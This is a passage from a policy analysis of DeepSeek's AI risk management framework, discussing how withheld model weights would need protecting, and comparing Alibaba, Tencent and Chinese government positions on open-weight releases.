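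The accounts cover who approves publishing a model, but they give the ethics committee no role in deciding who inside the company may open or copy one. It's uncertain whether anyone on the committee is responsible for that. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* translates 安全团队, one of the teams represented on the committee, as the "security" team, but in a policy about dangerous abilities the term could just as well mean the people who test models for safety.

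### Guarding a model that stays secret

A developer that publishes its weights has to protect them only between training and release, perhaps a few months, because after that a thief has no reason to steal them. If it withholds the model, it has to protect the weights for as long as the model is better than any a thief could download.

The policy's safety benefit also depends on security, because withholding a dangerous model helps only if its files are protected. If the committee decides that an L3 model is too dangerous to publish, a thief who copies it has the model without the online filters, and nobody can recall the copies. DeepSeek therefore needs stronger security for an L3 model than for an L1 model it is about to publish. Google DeepMind similarly recommends stronger security for more dangerous models. According to reports on DeepSeek's policy, a model's level affects its testing,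 approval and release, but the reports don't mention stronger security for higher levels.

The *Safety Security Framework* applies a similar idea to weaker models. It exempts any model weaker than an open-weight model already on the market from its security requirement, since an attacker would gain nothing by stealing it. DeepSeek's L1 uses almost the same comparison, so the company could easily attach security rules to its existing levels.

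DeepSeek assesses its website and API separately from downloads, and approval for one channel does not carry over to the other. The most likely result for a strong model is that customers can use it online but not download it. DeepSeek would then have to keep a copy of the weights with its public service. The database that Wiz found open in January 2025 was also part of that service.

The options for a model that fails the assessment can leave copies of dangerous weights that need protecting. If DeepSeek replaces a dangerous version or removes an ability from it, the original file still exists unless someone deletes it. Engineers may have good reasons to keep it, such as comparing the two versions, and a stored file that no product uses is easy to overlook. Releasing in stages could create a similar risk if DeepSeek first gives the weights to selected partners, because each partner would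 hold another copy that could leak.

DeepSeek may not have to keep a withheld model secret forever. It compares its models with the best open ones, so a model it withholds in 2027 could fall behind them a year or two later. DeepSeek could then publish the model, which would no longer be worth stealing. The reports don't mention any plan to reassess older models, but the design of the levels would allow it.

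### Alibaba, Tencent and the government

Alibaba, another signatory, kept some strong models off download sites before DeepSeek did. It publishes many of its Qwen models, and TechNode reported on 4 December that it had openly released another of the smaller ones, Qwen4-35B-A3B. But it has offered some flagships, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025, only through its own services. The wish to sell access is enough to explain this, so a closed flagship is not in itself evidence of concern about safety. Whatever the motive, Alibaba, like DeepSeek, has model weights to keep secret over the long term.

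Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with a reduced ability to help carry out cyberattacks, according to Actualno. This lets a company publish a model without the abilities it considers dangerous, similar to DeepSeek's option of removing an ability before release.

Whether the companies still have a more dangerous model to guard depends on how they limited the released one. If they filtered material about attacks out of the training data, the more dangerous version never existed. If they trained a fully capable model and then weakened it, they may still have the stronger version on their own servers, and a downloader has a better chance of restoring the ability with further training. The report does not say which method either company used.

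China's leaders have not publicly pushed companies towards withholding models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Webster (2026) recounted in August that observers had predicted since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 that the government would force developers to close their models, yet the open releases continued. In July, Xi Jinping had called for China to "encourage open source and openness". DeepSeek's renewed promise to publish weights is consistent with his call. DeepSeek presented the conditions as its own internal framework, and none of the press accounts mentions an order from the authorities.
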